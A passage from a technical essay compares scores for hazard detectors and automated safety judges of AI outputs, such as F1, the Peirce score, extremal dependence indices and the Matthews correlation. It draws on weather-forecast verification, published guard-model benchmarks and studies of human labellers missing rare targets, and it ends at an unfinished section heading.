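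About 45% of the answers (270 of 596) were harmful. The classifier caught 263 of those 270 and wrongly flagged 52 of the 326 harmless answers, a false-alarm rate of 16%. The same method works for the other judges, and the formula above then gives the F1 each would have at a base rate of 1%.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Peirce | F1 in the study | F1 at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
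| **HarmBench classifier** | 97.4% | 16.0% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini** | 64.8% | 12.6% | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 17.4% | 0.9% | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

At a base rate of 1%, the HarmBench classifier would raise 16 false alarms for every hazard it caught, and its F1 would fall from 0.90 to 0.11. Qwen2.5-7B misses more than four in five harmful answers, but its F1 would be higher because it would raise only about five false alarms for every hazard it caught. Qwen2.5-7B has the higher F1 at base rates below about 2.3%. The classifier has a far higher Peirce score at every base rate.

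The swap depends on very few answers. Qwen2.5-7B raised only three false alarms in the whole study, and if it had raised seven, the classifier would still be ahead at 1%.

As a quick correction for a judge that flags too much, Gao also suggests multiplying the share of answers it flags by its precision. In the study the classifier flagged 53% of answers, and 53% × 0.835 is 44%, close to the true 45%. But precision depends on the base rate. On a well-defended model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time, the classifier would flag about 17% of answers, and multiplying by the study's 0.835 would reduce this only to 14%. So precision has to be measured on a labelled sample of the same data, as Gao advises.

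All of these projections assume that the classifier's 16% false-alarm rate would hold for other traffic, but it probably wouldn't for an ordinary chatbot. Every harmless answer in the study was a response to a harmful request, so many of them probably looked suspicious. A classifier that flags 16% of those might flag almost no answers to questions about recipes or spreadsheets.

### Adding easy cases raises the Peirce score

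Ferro and Stephenson attach a condition to base-rate independence. The numbers of events and non-events in the sample may vary, but the sampled events must still represent all events, and the sampled non-events must still represent all non-events. A forecaster may score differently when tested only in winter than when tested all year. For hazard detectors, the mix of easy and hard cases has to stay the same within the hazards and within the safe outputs.

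Suppose a test set contains 100 hazards and 1,000 safe outputs that look dangerous, such as chemistry homework and crime fiction. A detector catches 90 of the hazards and flags 100 of the safe outputs, so its false-alarm rate is 10% and its Peirce score is 0.80. The tester then adds 9,000 obviously safe outputs, such as weather reports, and the detector passes them all. It has now flagged 100 of 10,000 safe outputs, so its false-alarm rate drops to 1% and its Peirce score rises to 0.89. F1 is 0.62 both times, because its formula doesn't include safe outputs that the detector correctly passes.

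The base rate in this example fell from 9% to 1%. In the earlier table, a fall in the base rate lowered F1 and left the Peirce score unchanged, but here the reverse happened. Weather forecasters have met the same apparent contradiction. In *Sensitivity of Several Performance Measures to Displacement Error, Bias, and Event Frequency*, Baldwin and Kain (2006) drew two circles of equal size on a map, one where it rained and one where rain was forecast, with their centres one radius apart. They then shrank both circles together, so that the rain covered 3% of the map instead of 28%. The forecast was still off by one radius, and 39% of the rainy area still lay inside the forecast circle. But the Peirce score rose from 0.15 to 0.37, because the forecast now correctly left much more of the map dry. The threat score, *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*), which always ranks forecasts in the same order as F1, stayed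 at 0.24.

In an earlier study, Mason (1989) found that the threat score depended strongly on how common the event was and that the Peirce score didn't. Baldwin and Kain attribute the difference between Mason's results and their own to what each study held constant. Mason kept the hit rate and false-alarm rate fixed, while they kept the relative positions of the circles fixed. To reproduce Mason's conditions on their map, they had to change both the forecast circle's size relative to the storm and its relative distance from the storm. They conclude that the effect of rarity on the scores depends on how the experimenter varies the event's frequency, and they advise comparing forecasts only over the same area.

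The reason hazards are rare determines which of the two cases better describes a real hazard detector. If a tester removes hazards at random from a test set, the two rates don't change and the formulas above apply. If the tester moves from borderline cases to ordinary traffic, hazards become rarer mostly because there are more outputs that are easily recognized as safe, so the false-alarm rate falls with the base rate.

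Adding easy safe outputs can also change which detector looks better. Suppose a second detector catches 95 of the 100 hazards but flags 400 of the 1,000 suspicious-looking safe outputs. On the original test set, its Peirce score is 0.55, against 0.80 for the first detector. After the tester adds the 9,000 easy outputs, the second detector's false-alarm rate falls to 4% and its Peirce score rises to 0.91, against 0.89 for the first. The F1 scores are the same on both test sets, at 0.32 for the second detector and 0.62 for the first. The second detector still raises 300 more false alarms to catch five more hazards, but the Peirce score gives a miss more weight relative to a false alarm as hazards become a smaller share of the test set.

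A tester can avoid this by reporting the false-alarm rate separately for suspicious-looking outputs and for ordinary ones. Readers can then weight the two rates to match their own traffic.

The mix of hazards can also change. Suppose half of the hazards are blatant and half are subtle, and a detector catches 99% of the blatant ones and 81% of the subtle ones, for an overall hit rate of 90%. If the chatbot's developer then trains away nine-tenths of the blatant hazards, most of the remaining hazards are subtle, and the hit rate falls to 83%. The Peirce score drops from 0.89 to 0.82, although the detector is unchanged.

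### Messages, conversations and agent runs

How rare hazards are depends partly on what the tester counts as one output. Forecasters make a similar choice when they decide how large an area each forecast covers. Ebert and Milne quote Adolphus Greely, the US Army's chief signal officer, who complained in 1887 that the track of a tornado was "almost infinitesimal" compared with the state where it struck. He believed that forecasting a tornado for a whole state or county would do more harm than the tornado, even if the forecast was certain to be right. For many years afterwards, US forecasters avoided the word "tornado".

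Ebert and Milne call this the scope problem. A warning for a large area is likely to come true but gives little information about where the danger is. Narrowing the area makes the warning more useful, but the event becomes rarer, so Ebert and Milne expect more false warnings. Avalanche services usually issue forecasts for regions of at least 100 square kilometres, while avalanches happen on single slopes. In a large enough region, an avalanche somewhere is no longer rare.

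How rare a hazard is also depends on whether testers score single messages, whole conversations or entire agent runs, in which a model works through a task in many steps. Suppose one message in 1,000 is hazardous, no conversation or run contains more than one hazardous message, and the example detector checks every message. Suppose also that testers count a conversation or run as flagged if the detector flags any message in it. If false alarms occur independently on 1% of safe messages, a safe conversation of 20 messages has an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99^20), and a safe run of 200 messages has an 87% chance.

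| Unit | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Peirce | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single message** | 0.1% | 90.0% | 1.0% | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| **Conversation of 20 messages** | 2% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| **Agent run of 200 messages** | 20% | 98.6% | 86.6% | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The detector and its flags are identical in all three rows, but the Peirce score falls from 0.89 to 0.12 while F1 more than doubles. Flagging every run would give almost as high an F1, so the increase doesn't show that the detector is good. The hit rate rises partly because the detector flags some hazardous runs for a harmless message. The Peirce score would probably fall less in real traffic, because false alarms tend to cluster. A long conversation about medication might set off the detector ten times, while most other conversations never do.

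Scoring over a larger unit can also make a detector look better for a legitimate reason. Bodnar, Rousseau-Rizzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid*, trained a model to predict ice on power lines in Québec, where ice formed in 3.7% of hours. When they scored each hour separately, F1 was typically between 0.40 and 0.45 over the first day, because the model often had trouble predicting the exact hour. When they scored only whether ice would form at some point in a six-hour window, the scores were higher and steadier, because a forecast that was one hour off could count as a hit instead of a false alarm and a miss.

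Bodnar and colleagues used longer windows because power companies often act on that timescale, for example when they send a crew to remove ice. It makes sense to score hazard detectors the same way, by the unit the system acts on. If the system blocks single messages, testers should score messages, and if a flag stops an entire agent run, they should score runs. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per message can stop 87% of harmless runs when each run has many messages.

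### For very rare hazards, the Peirce score approaches the hit rate

According to Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, Doswell and colleagues noted in 1990 that the Peirce score behaves like the hit rate as events become very rare. To see why, let *B* be the number of flags per hazard. The false-alarm rate is then

*F* = (*B* − *H*)*p* / (1 − *p*)

If *B* and *H* stay the same while *p* shrinks, *F* shrinks towards zero and the Peirce score approaches the hit rate. The example detector raises 1.89 flags per hazard at a base rate of 1%. If it kept that ratio and its hit rate of 0.90 at a base rate of 0.1%, its false-alarm rate would be 0.1% and its Peirce score 0.899. CAWCR points out the same tendency in Finley's tornado forecasts, where the hit rate was 0.55 and the Peirce score 0.52.

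In the table of four base rates, the Peirce score stayed at 0.89 because the false-alarm rate was fixed, while the number of flags per hazard rose from 0.9 to almost 11. Few operators would accept that many flags. Operators would more likely raise the threshold as hazards became rarer, which would lower the false-alarm rate.

Stephenson and colleagues add that the result holds only for forecasts whose hit rate falls more slowly than that of random forecasts as events become rarer. Random forecasts have a Peirce score of zero no matter how rare the events are.

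The practical objection to a score close to the hit rate is that it encourages forecasters to warn too often. When rain covered 3% of their map, Baldwin and Kain found that false alarms barely changed the Peirce score, and that a misplaced forecast scored best if it covered a larger area than the storm. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are hazards. A detector with a high threshold catches 90 of them and raises 99 false alarms. When its developer lowers the threshold, it catches 95 and raises 3,099 false alarms. The Peirce score rises from 0.90 to 0.92, while F1 falls from 0.62 to 0.06. Reviewers now have to read 3,194 flagged outputs instead of 189 to catch five more hazards.

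At this base rate, the Peirce score accepts up to 999 extra false alarms for each extra catch, however minor the hazard.

In forecasting, the hit rate itself also tends to fall as events become rarer. Stephenson and colleagues studied 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, the hit rate and the Peirce score both fell towards zero. This happened for the Met Office's weather model and for a crude rule that predicted a repeat of the previous six hours. The model was still better, but the difference became hard to see, and scores near zero could give the impression that heavy rain can't be forecast.

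Here the events became rarer because the definition became stricter. The same would happen if hazard testers first counted every policy breach and then only the most serious ones. If the definition stays the same and the traffic contains fewer hazards of the same kind, the hit rate should not fall.

### The extremal dependence indices

Stephenson and colleagues proposed a score that doesn't vanish for extreme events, the extreme dependency score. At Eskdalemuir it settled at about 0.65 for the Met Office model and 0.35 for the crude rule. But Ferro and Stephenson found serious faults in it. The score depends on the base rate, and it ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who always predicts the event gets a perfect 1. They replaced it with the extremal dependence index (EDI) and a symmetric version (SEDI):

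EDI = (log *F* − log *H*) / (log *F* + log *H*)

SEDI = [log *F* − log *H* − log(1 − *F*) + log(1 − *H*)] / [log *F* + log *H* + log(1 − *F*) + log(1 − *H*)]

Both scores range from −1 to 1 and are zero for random forecasts, where *H* equals *F*. SEDI is symmetric, meaning it stays the same if you swap the names of events and non-events.

EDI uses logarithms to compare how fast the two rates shrink. Suppose the hit rate is 10% (10⁻¹) and the false-alarm rate is 1% (10⁻²). EDI is then (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.33. For a more extreme event, the hit rate might fall to 1% (10⁻²) and the false-alarm rate to 0.01% (10⁻⁴). EDI is then (4 − 2)/(4 + 2), again 0.33, while the Peirce score has dropped from 0.09 to 0.01. Researchers have used SEDI to check rainfall forecasts from ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, and from the Met Office, according to an ECMWF report.

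For hazard detectors, the indices solve less than they seem to. The table applies them to the detectors discussed above.

| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Peirce | EDI | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspicious-looking safe outputs only** | 90% | 10% | 0.800 | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| **Same detector, 9,000 easy outputs added** | 90% | 1% | 0.890 | 0.955 | 0.967 |
| **HarmBench classifier** | 97.4% | 16.0% | 0.815 | 0.972 | 0.930 |
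| **Cautious threshold** | 90% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.970 | 0.977 |
| **Lower threshold** | 95% | 3.1% | 0.919 | 0.971 | 0.975 |

EDI and SEDI are both calculated from the hit rate and false-alarm rate, so easy safe outputs raise them just as they raise the Peirce score. The lower threshold adds 3,000 false alarms, yet EDI rises slightly and SEDI falls by only 0.002. The HarmBench classifier scores higher than the example detector in the second row on EDI but lower on SEDI.

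Ferro and Stephenson recommend recalibrating forecasts before scoring them, so that the number of warnings equals the number of events. The example detector flags 1,890 outputs when there are 1,000 hazards, so a tester would have to raise its threshold until it flagged only 1,000. That would stop a developer from gaining by over-warning. But a tester can't do this if the detector outputs only yes or no, and the resulting score is for a threshold that the operator may never use. An operator who deliberately accepts two or three flags per hazard wants to know how well the detector works at that setting.

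The indices also break down when a detector makes no errors of one kind. If there are no misses and the other three cells of the table aren't empty, EDI equals 1, so a detector that catches every hazard but also flags half of all safe outputs gets a perfect score. SEDI is undefined if any cell is empty. When hazards are very rare, a test may contain only a few, and a good detector could easily catch them all.

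## Which score picks the better detector of unsafe AI outputs?

The best score depends on what the detector is for. Most comparisons of safety classifiers use F1 as the main score, while researchers at Meta have argued for the Peirce score when testers use an automated judge to compare models. When hazards are rare, neither score reliably picks the judge that needs the fewest outputs to tell two models apart. The Matthews correlation is better at this. Operators who use a detector to block outputs or send them to reviewers need other figures. We still assume that every label is correct.

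### What developers report

garak is an open-source tool that probes language models for weaknesses, and its detectors look for failures such as a successful jailbreak. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, its developers rank the detectors by F1 and sort them into five tiers, from Excellent (above 0.8) to Critical (0.2 or below). The cut-offs are the same however common the failures are in the test set. The example detector, which catches 90% of hazards and flags 1% of safe outputs, would be Excellent if one output in ten were a hazard, Good at a base rate of 1% and Critical at 0.1%. A detector that flagged everything would be Good on a test set that is half hazards, with an F1 of 0.67.

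The tool's results file also lists the share of safe outputs that each detector passes, so users can calculate the Peirce score. According to the documentation, some uses may call for prioritizing precision or recall.

An average of several F1 scores has the same weakness. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, Artificial Analysis ran guard models on three sets of user prompts and averaged the three F1 scores with equal weight. About 7% of the prompts in one set, ToxicChat, are toxic, while 200 of the 450 in another, XSTest, are unsafe. A guard model that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 10% of the safe ones in both sets would have an F1 of 0.56 on ToxicChat and 0.89 on XSTest, so its average would depend heavily on which sets Artificial Analysis chose. Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA, whose guard models were in the comparison, but states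 that it did the analysis independently.

Many developers now publish a pair of rates next to the headline score. Artificial Analysis charts recall against specificity, the share of safe content that a model allows (one minus the false-alarm rate). *HazardAuditor* (2026), which introduces a detector for computer-use agents, reports a mean F1 of 89.8% across three benchmarks. It also gives precision and recall for each benchmark, since detectors with similar accuracy can make very different mixes of errors. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026), which covers systems that try to stop a conversation before it turns harmful, reports the share of harmful conversations flagged before the first failure and the share of benign conversations flagged at any point. The AILuminate benchmark team tracks its ensemble's false-safe rate, a measure of hazards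 that the ensemble passes as safe.

### Fourteen guard models, three rankings

The choice of score can change which detector ranks first, even on a large test. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guard models on 79,331 texts, 54.7% of which counted as unsafe. They ranked the models by recall because they consider missed harm a greater risk than a false alarm. They don't report false-alarm rates, but we can calculate them from the base rate and each model's recall and precision. The table shows seven of the models.

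| Guard model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | F1 | Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen Guard** | 84.0% | 46.0% | 0.756 | 0.38 |
| **Nemotron Safety** | 77.3% | 31.2% | 0.761 | 0.46 |
| **WildGuard** | 73.8% | 33.2% | 0.734 | 0.41 |
| **Granite Guardian** | 68.8% | 25.1% | 0.726 | 0.44 |
| **DynaGuard** | 66.6% | 23.8% | 0.715 | 0.43 |
| **ShieldGemma** | 45.5% | 11.9% | 0.586 | 0.34 |
| **GPT-OSS Safeguard** | 24.9% | 7.2% | 0.380 | 0.18 |
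| ***Flagging everything*** | 100% | 100% | 0.707 | 0 |

Qwen Guard ranks first of the 14 detectors on recall, second on F1 and seventh on the Peirce score. A rule that flags every output would beat all 14 on recall and eight of them on F1.

The Peirce ranking is uncertain because the paper's confusion matrices disagree with its table of results. For every model except Qwen Guard, the matrices show more false alarms than the table implies. If the matrices are right, Qwen Guard is second on the Peirce score, just behind Nemotron Safety. The figures above are based on the table because its recall, precision and accuracy are consistent with one another.

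When hazards are rare, the Peirce score favors more flagging than F1 does. The reverse is true in this test set, which has more hazards than safe texts. A miss lowers the Peirce score only 0.83 times as much as a false alarm does, but it lowers F1 more than a false alarm does. Qwen Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. Counting it as safe would lower the hit rate from 84% to 47% and the false-alarm rate from 46% to 7%. F1 would fall from 0.76 to 0.61, but the Peirce score would rise slightly, from 0.38 to 0.40. A developer who tunes for F1 on a test set like this one will therefore get a detector that flags freely, and may then deploy it where nearly everything is safe.

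Harsh and colleagues also varied the definition of unsafe. Most of their texts, including every safe one, come from a collection with automated toxicity scores, and they counted a text as unsafe if its score was above 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, 90.6% of the test set is unsafe, and the five models with the highest recall rank by F1 in the order Qwen Guard, Nemotron Safety, WildGuard, MD-Judge, Granite Guardian. With a cut-off of 0.7, 24.5% is unsafe and the order is reversed. Harsh and colleagues describe the rankings as stable, which is true of recall but not of F1. Qwen Guard also falls from second of the five to last on the Peirce score, because a stricter definition of unsafe changes which texts count as safe, and so changes the false-alarm rate.

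Both this comparison and the one by Artificial Analysis tested guard models on prompts rather than on a model's outputs, so the rankings may not hold for outputs.

### The argument for the Peirce score

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, start from the job that an automated judge does. Testers run the judge on answers from several models and compare the shares that it flags. If a share *x* of a model's answers are hazards, and the judge has hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*, it will flag a share

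*y* = *Hx* + *F*(1 − *x*)

If another model's true rate is higher by Δ*x*, the share flagged will be higher by

Δ*y* = (*H* − *F*) Δ*x*

The factor *H* − *F* is the Peirce score, which Collot and colleagues call Youden's *J*. A judge with a *J* of 0.61 shrinks a true difference of 10 percentage points to 6.1 points, and one with a *J* of 0.49 shrinks it to 4.9. They conclude that testers should choose the judge with the highest *J*. For publication they prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the specificity. It equals (*J* + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order, and they find its scale from 0 to 1 easier to explain. But a judge that flags everything gets 0.5, which looks better than its *J* of zero.

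One example compares two judges of safety violations on 1,000 labelled answers, of which 83 (8.3%) were violations. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69.

| | Hit rate | Specificity | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| **Judge B** | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

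F1 and accuracy favour B. Collot and colleagues call B the wrong choice, since it preserves less of any true difference between models.

They also want a score that gives both classes equal weight and doesn't depend on the base rate of the labelled test set, or on whether the tester calls "unsafe" or "safe" the positive class. Equal weighting leads to the same formula as the heavier penalty for misses that Ebert and Milne asked for. With 83 violations and 917 safe answers, it makes each miss count 11 times as much as each false alarm.

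To test the argument more widely, Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices between judges. Each choice involved three judges with random hit rates and false-alarm rates, and five models whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. Each judge estimated the models' rates from a sample of answers, and the best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Each judge was also scored on a separate simulated test set with labels. The researchers then counted how often the top-scoring judge was also the best one.

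| Score used to choose | Best judge chosen | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Balanced accuracy** | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| **Macro-F1** | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| **Accuracy** | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| **F1** | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for violations and the F1 for safe answers. The average loss is nearly three times as large with F1 as with balanced accuracy.

The paper is inconsistent about the sample sizes used for this table. The main text gives 200 answers per model and a test set of 800, while the appendix gives 2,000 for both. This matters because sampling noise is much smaller with 2,000 answers than with 200. But balanced accuracy still performed better in further runs with different sample sizes.

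A bigger worry is that the candidate judges were unrealistic. The simulation drew their hit rates and false-alarm rates independently from the whole range between 0 and 1, so half of them were worse than guessing. F1 can give a high score to a judge that flags almost everything, so a simulation with many such judges will make F1 look bad, even though developers would quickly discard most of them.

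The models also had a high violation rate, averaging about 25%. Collot and colleagues ran a version with "very rare" violations, and balanced accuracy again had the smallest loss. But they made violations rare in the labelled test set, at 0.5% to 5%, rather than in the models being compared. The simulation therefore doesn't show which judge is best when every model is nearly safe.

### False alarms add noise

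The slope argument leaves out sampling noise. If testers could collect unlimited outputs, any judge with a Peirce score *J* above zero would rank the models correctly, and dividing the measured difference by *J* would undo the shrinkage. With finite samples, the size of *J* matters because chance can hide a small measured difference. False alarms cancel out of the average difference but still add noise.

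Suppose testers collect *n* outputs from each of two models and the judge flags a share of about *q* in both. The measured difference then has a standard error of √(2*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), while the difference they hope to see is *J* Δ*x*. Dividing one by the other gives the strength of the signal relative to the noise:

signal-to-noise ratio = Δ*x* √(*n*/2) × *J* / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Only the last factor depends on the judge. The number of outputs needed to detect a given difference is inversely proportional to the square of that factor. Collot and colleagues don't make this calculation, but we can do it with the counts they published for judges A and B.

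| Base rate in the models | Share flagged by A | Share flagged by B | *J*/√(*q*(1 − *q*)), A | *J*/√(*q*(1 − *q*)), B | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 45% | 32% | 1.23 | 1.05 | B needs 38% more |
| **30%** | 33% | 22% | 1.31 | 1.18 | B needs 23% more |
| **8.3%** | 20% | 12% | 1.55 | 1.53 | B needs 2% more |
| **1%** | 15% | 8% | 1.71 | 1.81 | A needs 11% more |
| **0.1%** | 15% | 8% | 1.74 | 1.86 | A needs 14% more |

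When hazards are common, A is clearly better, as Collot and colleagues argue. At the 8.3% base rate in their example, the two judges are practically tied, and below about 7% B is better. At a base rate of 0.1%, nearly everything that either judge flags is a false alarm, and A's steeper slope doesn't make up for raising almost twice as many false alarms as B.

A 14% difference is modest, and neither judge would be much use for this job. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% at two standard errors, testers would need about 2.6 million outputs from each model with judge A and 2.3 million with judge B. With a judge that made no mistakes, they would need about 12,000. These figures assume independent samples. If both models answer the same prompts, the judge may raise false alarms on the same prompts for both, and some of the noise will cancel.

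Collot and colleagues' other example fits their argument less well. In it, two judges check whether responses follow a required format, on a test set with a base rate of 20%. Judge A catches 50 of 200 positive cases and raises 20 false alarms among 800 negatives. Judge B catches 40 and raises no false alarms. The Peirce score is 0.225 for A and 0.20 for B, so Collot and colleagues choose A. A also has the higher F1, at 0.37 to B's 0.33. But detecting the same difference would take 34% more outputs with A than with B, even at this fairly high base rate.

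The gap widens as the behaviour becomes rarer. B's false-alarm rate is probably not zero, since raising no false alarms on 800 negatives is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4%. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, B would need about a fifth as many outputs as A when the base rate is 0.1%.

For a fixed base rate *p*, multiplying the factor in the table by √(*p*(1 − *p*)) gives the Matthews correlation, so the judge with the highest Matthews correlation needs the fewest outputs. In the format example, the correlation is 0.35 for A and 0.41 for B. Ebert and Milne object to scores that divide by the number of predictions when the aim is to rate a forecaster's skill, but here the number of flags belongs in the formula because it determines the noise.

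The Matthews correlation depends on the base rate, and the base rate that matters is that of the models being compared. On the labelled test set in the safety example, judge A scores 0.427 and judge B 0.423. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same hit rates and false-alarm rates give 0.055 and 0.059, putting B ahead. Testers therefore need to measure these two rates on the labelled set, then calculate the correlation for the base rate they expect. F1 would also rank B higher at 0.1%, but it ranked the wrong detector higher in the format example, so it isn't a dependable substitute.

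### When the judge treats two models differently

With or without the noise, the calculation assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Collot and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that language models sometimes favour their own answers or those of related models. When hazards are rare, even a tiny difference in error rates matters. With judge A, a true rise from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the share flagged by 0.06 percentage points. If A's false-alarm rate were 14.50% on one model and 14.56% on the other, the share flagged would differ by the same amount with no true difference between the models. Collecting more outputs wouldn't average out this error.

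Models differ in style, and style can cause false alarms. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) describes how automated judges score empty promises, such as a reply that announces a step-by-step guide and then stops. One judge gave such replies an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, even though its instructions explicitly classed them as not harmful. This judge could therefore rate a model that often begins to comply and then breaks off as much more dangerous than one that refuses outright, although neither gives the user any harmful information.

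*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found a similarly uneven error in a validation exercise, though its automated judge rated the quality of submissions rather than hazards. Submissions that people had produced with GPT models received an average rating of 3.85 from the judge and 3.52 from human raters. Those produced with Claude models averaged 3.56 from the judge and 3.40 from the humans. The gap between the two model families was therefore 0.29 in the judge's ratings, compared with 0.12 in the human ratings. The comparison used only a sample of submissions, so part of the discrepancy could be chance.

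When the true failure rate is near zero, false alarms can account for all of the measured rate. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) measured how often a chatbot described calm conditions while an official weather alert was in force. For the version with access to the alerts, an automated rule gave a failure rate of 3.0%, but the final hand labels showed no failures in 66 responses. For the version without access, the hand-labelled rate was 37.7%. A three-point error hardly matters when comparing those two versions, but it could easily decide a comparison between two versions that both have the alerts.

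Collot and colleagues recommend including answers from several models in the labelled test set to reveal such biases. Testers should then calculate the false-alarm rate separately for each model. For rare hazards, this check probably matters more than the choice between the Peirce score and the Matthews correlation.

### Blocking outputs

For an operator who uses a detector to block flagged outputs rather than to estimate a quantity, the relevant figures are the hit rate, which determines how much harm gets through, and the false-alarm rate, which determines how many legitimate answers users lose. Collot and colleagues accept that their recommendation doesn't cover this case well, noting that the judge with the higher balanced accuracy may raise more false alarms and that safety teams may want very high recall. They advise reporting the raw rates alongside any single score.

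If the two safety judges were used as filters, replacing B with A would catch 193 more of every 1,000 hazards but also block another 7% of safe outputs. For each extra hazard caught, that means 4 extra false blocks at a base rate of 8.3%, 36 at 1%, and 362 at 0.1%. A has the higher Peirce score in all three cases, whether the hazard is an insult or a recipe for a nerve agent.

Artificial Analysis puts specificity first for social platforms, consumer chat and creative tools, because users tire of unnecessary refusals and a few misses are tolerable. For clinical tools and child safety, it puts recall first, and it considers recall on the harms specific to the product more important than overall F1.

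Harsh and colleagues go further and treat recall as the main measure for all safety-critical uses. They are right that a detector such as GPT-OSS Safeguard, which missed 75% of the unsafe texts in their test, can't be the only protection, however precise it is. But recall alone isn't enough to rank detectors. A workable rule is to set the highest false-alarm rate that users will tolerate, measured on ordinary traffic, and then choose the detector with the highest recall at that rate.

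### Sending flagged outputs to reviewers

When people read every flagged output before anyone acts on it, precision and hit rate are the useful scores. F1 combines the two, but testers have to calculate it for the base rate of the operator's own traffic, and it doesn't account for how much the reviewers can read.

That limit can decide which detector is better. Suppose 100,000 outputs contain 1,000 hazards. Judge A would flag 15,118 outputs, including 759 hazards, for a precision of 5.0%. Judge B would flag 8,016, including 566 hazards, for a precision of 7.1%. If the reviewers can read only 8,016 outputs, they would see 566 hazards using B, but about 402 using A, because they could read only a random sample of A's flags. If they can read 15,118, they would see 759 hazards using A. Using B, they would see 566, plus about 34 more if they also read a random sample of the outputs B didn't flag.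 They would see the same number of hazards with either judge if they could read about 11,600 outputs.

If the detector gives each output a score instead of a yes or no, the operator can skip the sampling and send reviewers the highest-scoring outputs until their time runs out. The best detector is then the one that puts the most hazards among the outputs they have time to review. At a fixed number of flags, the hit rate, precision, F1 and the Peirce score all rise with each extra hazard caught, so the same detector scores best on all of them.

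## What mistakes do human judges make when hazards are rare?

When targets are rare, human judges can become more prone to misses or to false alarms. People who get feedback on their answers, or who know that targets are rare, tend to miss more of them. People who work without feedback on a loosely defined category sometimes start labelling harmless cases as targets. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with photographs, X-rays and blood cells, so a tester can use it to decide which errors to look for in labels of AI outputs, but not to predict how large those errors will be. From here on, we no longer assume that every label is correct.

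### People miss more of what they seldom see

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. They also decided much faster that an image had no tool when tools were rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found it with letters, driving hazards, airport baggage, mammograms and skin lesions.

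Judges may also be more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare, even if they often see other targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The rarest items were probably also the least familiar, which could explain part of the gap. Still, a labelling team that sees attempted fraud every day and instructions for a nerve agent twice a year could do well on hazards overall but badly on nerve agents.

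Some of these misses are slips. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that they can often correct a hasty "no" if they get the chance. But in later experiments with realistic luggage X-rays, people still missed rare targets more often even when they could correct their last answer.

The larger part of the effect seems to be reluctance to say yes. Signal detection theory separates this reluctance from the ability to tell targets and non-targets apart, using two quantities calculated from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

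*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Here *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means the person tells the two apart better, and a higher *c*, called the criterion, means the person is more inclined to answer "no".

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which 1% to 30% of trials had a target and one in which about half did. Rarity shifted the criterion towards "no" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but had no reliable influence on *d′*. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported bigger shifts, which can happen when striking results are more likely to be published. Caruso and colleagues also could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly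 140 qualifying comparisons.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of hazards and mislabels 10% of safe outputs when the two are equally common. If the judge becomes more reluctant to call outputs hazardous, with *c* rising from 0 to 0.78 and *d′* unchanged, the hit rate falls to 69% and the false-alarm rate to 2%. On the example's 1,000 hazards and 99,000 safe outputs, the judge misses 210 more hazards but raises 7,920 fewer false alarms, so the total number of wrong labels falls from 10,000 to 2,290. A judge who wants to be right as often as possible therefore has good reason to make this shift, and paying judges for accuracy encourages them to miss hazards.

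### A field experiment with blood cells

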